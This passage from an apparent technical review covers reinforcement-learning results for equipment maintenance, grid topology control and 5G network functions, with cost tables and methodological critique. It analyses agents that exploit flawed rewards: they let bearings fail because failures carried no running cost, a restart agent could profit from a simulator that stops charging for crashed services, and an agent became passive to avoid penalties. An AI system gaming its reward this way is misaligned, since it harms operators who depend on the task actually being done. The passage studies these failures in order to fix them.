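Lee and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic explanation, that the agents neglected repairs because most failures lay far beyond their effective horizon. A simpler explanation is the reward, which assigns no running costs to a failed bearing. Letting all six fail therefore saves more than 40,000 units, and doing nothing costs less than the planner's schedule until the penalty reaches about 6,940 per failure.

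The horizon is also a poor explanation because the agents could see how much life each bearing had left. An agent can wait to repair a bearing until it is one step away from failing and incurring the penalty. At γ = 0.99, a repair at that point costs 25 units plus about 100 in discounted running costs, so it is worthwhile if the penalty is above about 125. At γ = 0.999, the running costs come to about 1,000, which raises that threshold to roughly 1,050. Raising γ therefore makes repairs less attractive under this reward.

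In the experiment, raising γ to 0.999 made almost no difference. This may be because the researchers saved several versions of each agent during training and kept the one with the lowest undiscounted cost. For penalties up to 5,000, that method favours any version that never repairs anything. At a penalty of 10,000, doing nothing costs more than the planner's schedule, so the agents had failed to learn a good policy. Agents trained with PPO did better there, with an average cost of 54,780 and 1.2 failures.

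A restart agent could have the same problem if users stop sending requests to a crashed service, because no requests would fail and the simulator may stop deducting units. The team should leave a crashed service alone in a test episode and check that the simulator keeps deducting units until someone fixes the service.

### Other maintenance, grid and telecom experiments

Other maintenance studies differ on whether γ matters. *Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance* (2026) found that for one representative pipe, changing γ altered the expected cost but not the structure of the best policy. Raising the weight on maintenance costs did alter that structure. The policy postponed or abandoned repairs, and losses from poor service then rose rapidly. *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* (2025) varied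 γ from 1.0 to 0.1 over a 20-year plan and found that low values improved service more quickly, but the improvements tapered off in later years. These results are compatible, since γ may have crossed a switching point only in the second study.

Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, varied the weights on three objectives for a small simulated power grid: keeping lines below their limits, staying close to the normal layout, and switching rarely. They compared the resulting policies with one trained only on line loading. The table shows how much of a week-long episode the grid survived on average:

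| Random line disconnections | Three objectives | Line loading only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Up to two a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
| Up to four a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |

The comparison favours the three-objective policies because, for each random seed, the researchers trained a set of them and kept the one that survived longest. Part of the advantage may therefore come from having more candidates. The researchers also used only two test scenarios, and the policy trained on line loading survived longer with four disconnections a day than with two, which suggests a lot of random variation. The results are weak evidence that discouraging switching makes a grid more reliable. A team that trains several restart agents should choose among them using one set of alarms and report results on another.

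Soussi and colleagues' 5G agents had to weigh security against operating costs and network performance. Restarting a function increased packet loss by an average of 7% for about a second, and moving it increased the loss by 33%. The researchers set γ close to 1 and compared training algorithms without varying γ or the cost of a restart. These are the average rewards per step:

| Policy | Reward per step |
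|---|---|
| Best multi-objective agent | −0.193 |
| Fixed rule based on each function's priority | −0.212 |
| PPO | −0.39 |
| Random actions | −0.443 |
| DQN | −0.647 |
| A2C, another standard algorithm | −29 |

The best agent lost half as much as PPO but only 9% less than the fixed rule. It tended to restart functions instead of moving them, and restarting disrupted traffic less.

The A2C agent learned to do nothing. The simulator had room for 100 network functions but only four existed, and the agent was penalized for choosing one that didn't exist. Soussi and colleagues think it stopped acting to avoid these penalties, so the penalty for restarts was probably not the cause. If a restart agent becomes passive in this way, lowering the restart penalty may not help. The team should first make invalid choices unavailable, such as restarting a service that is already restarting, and then retrain.
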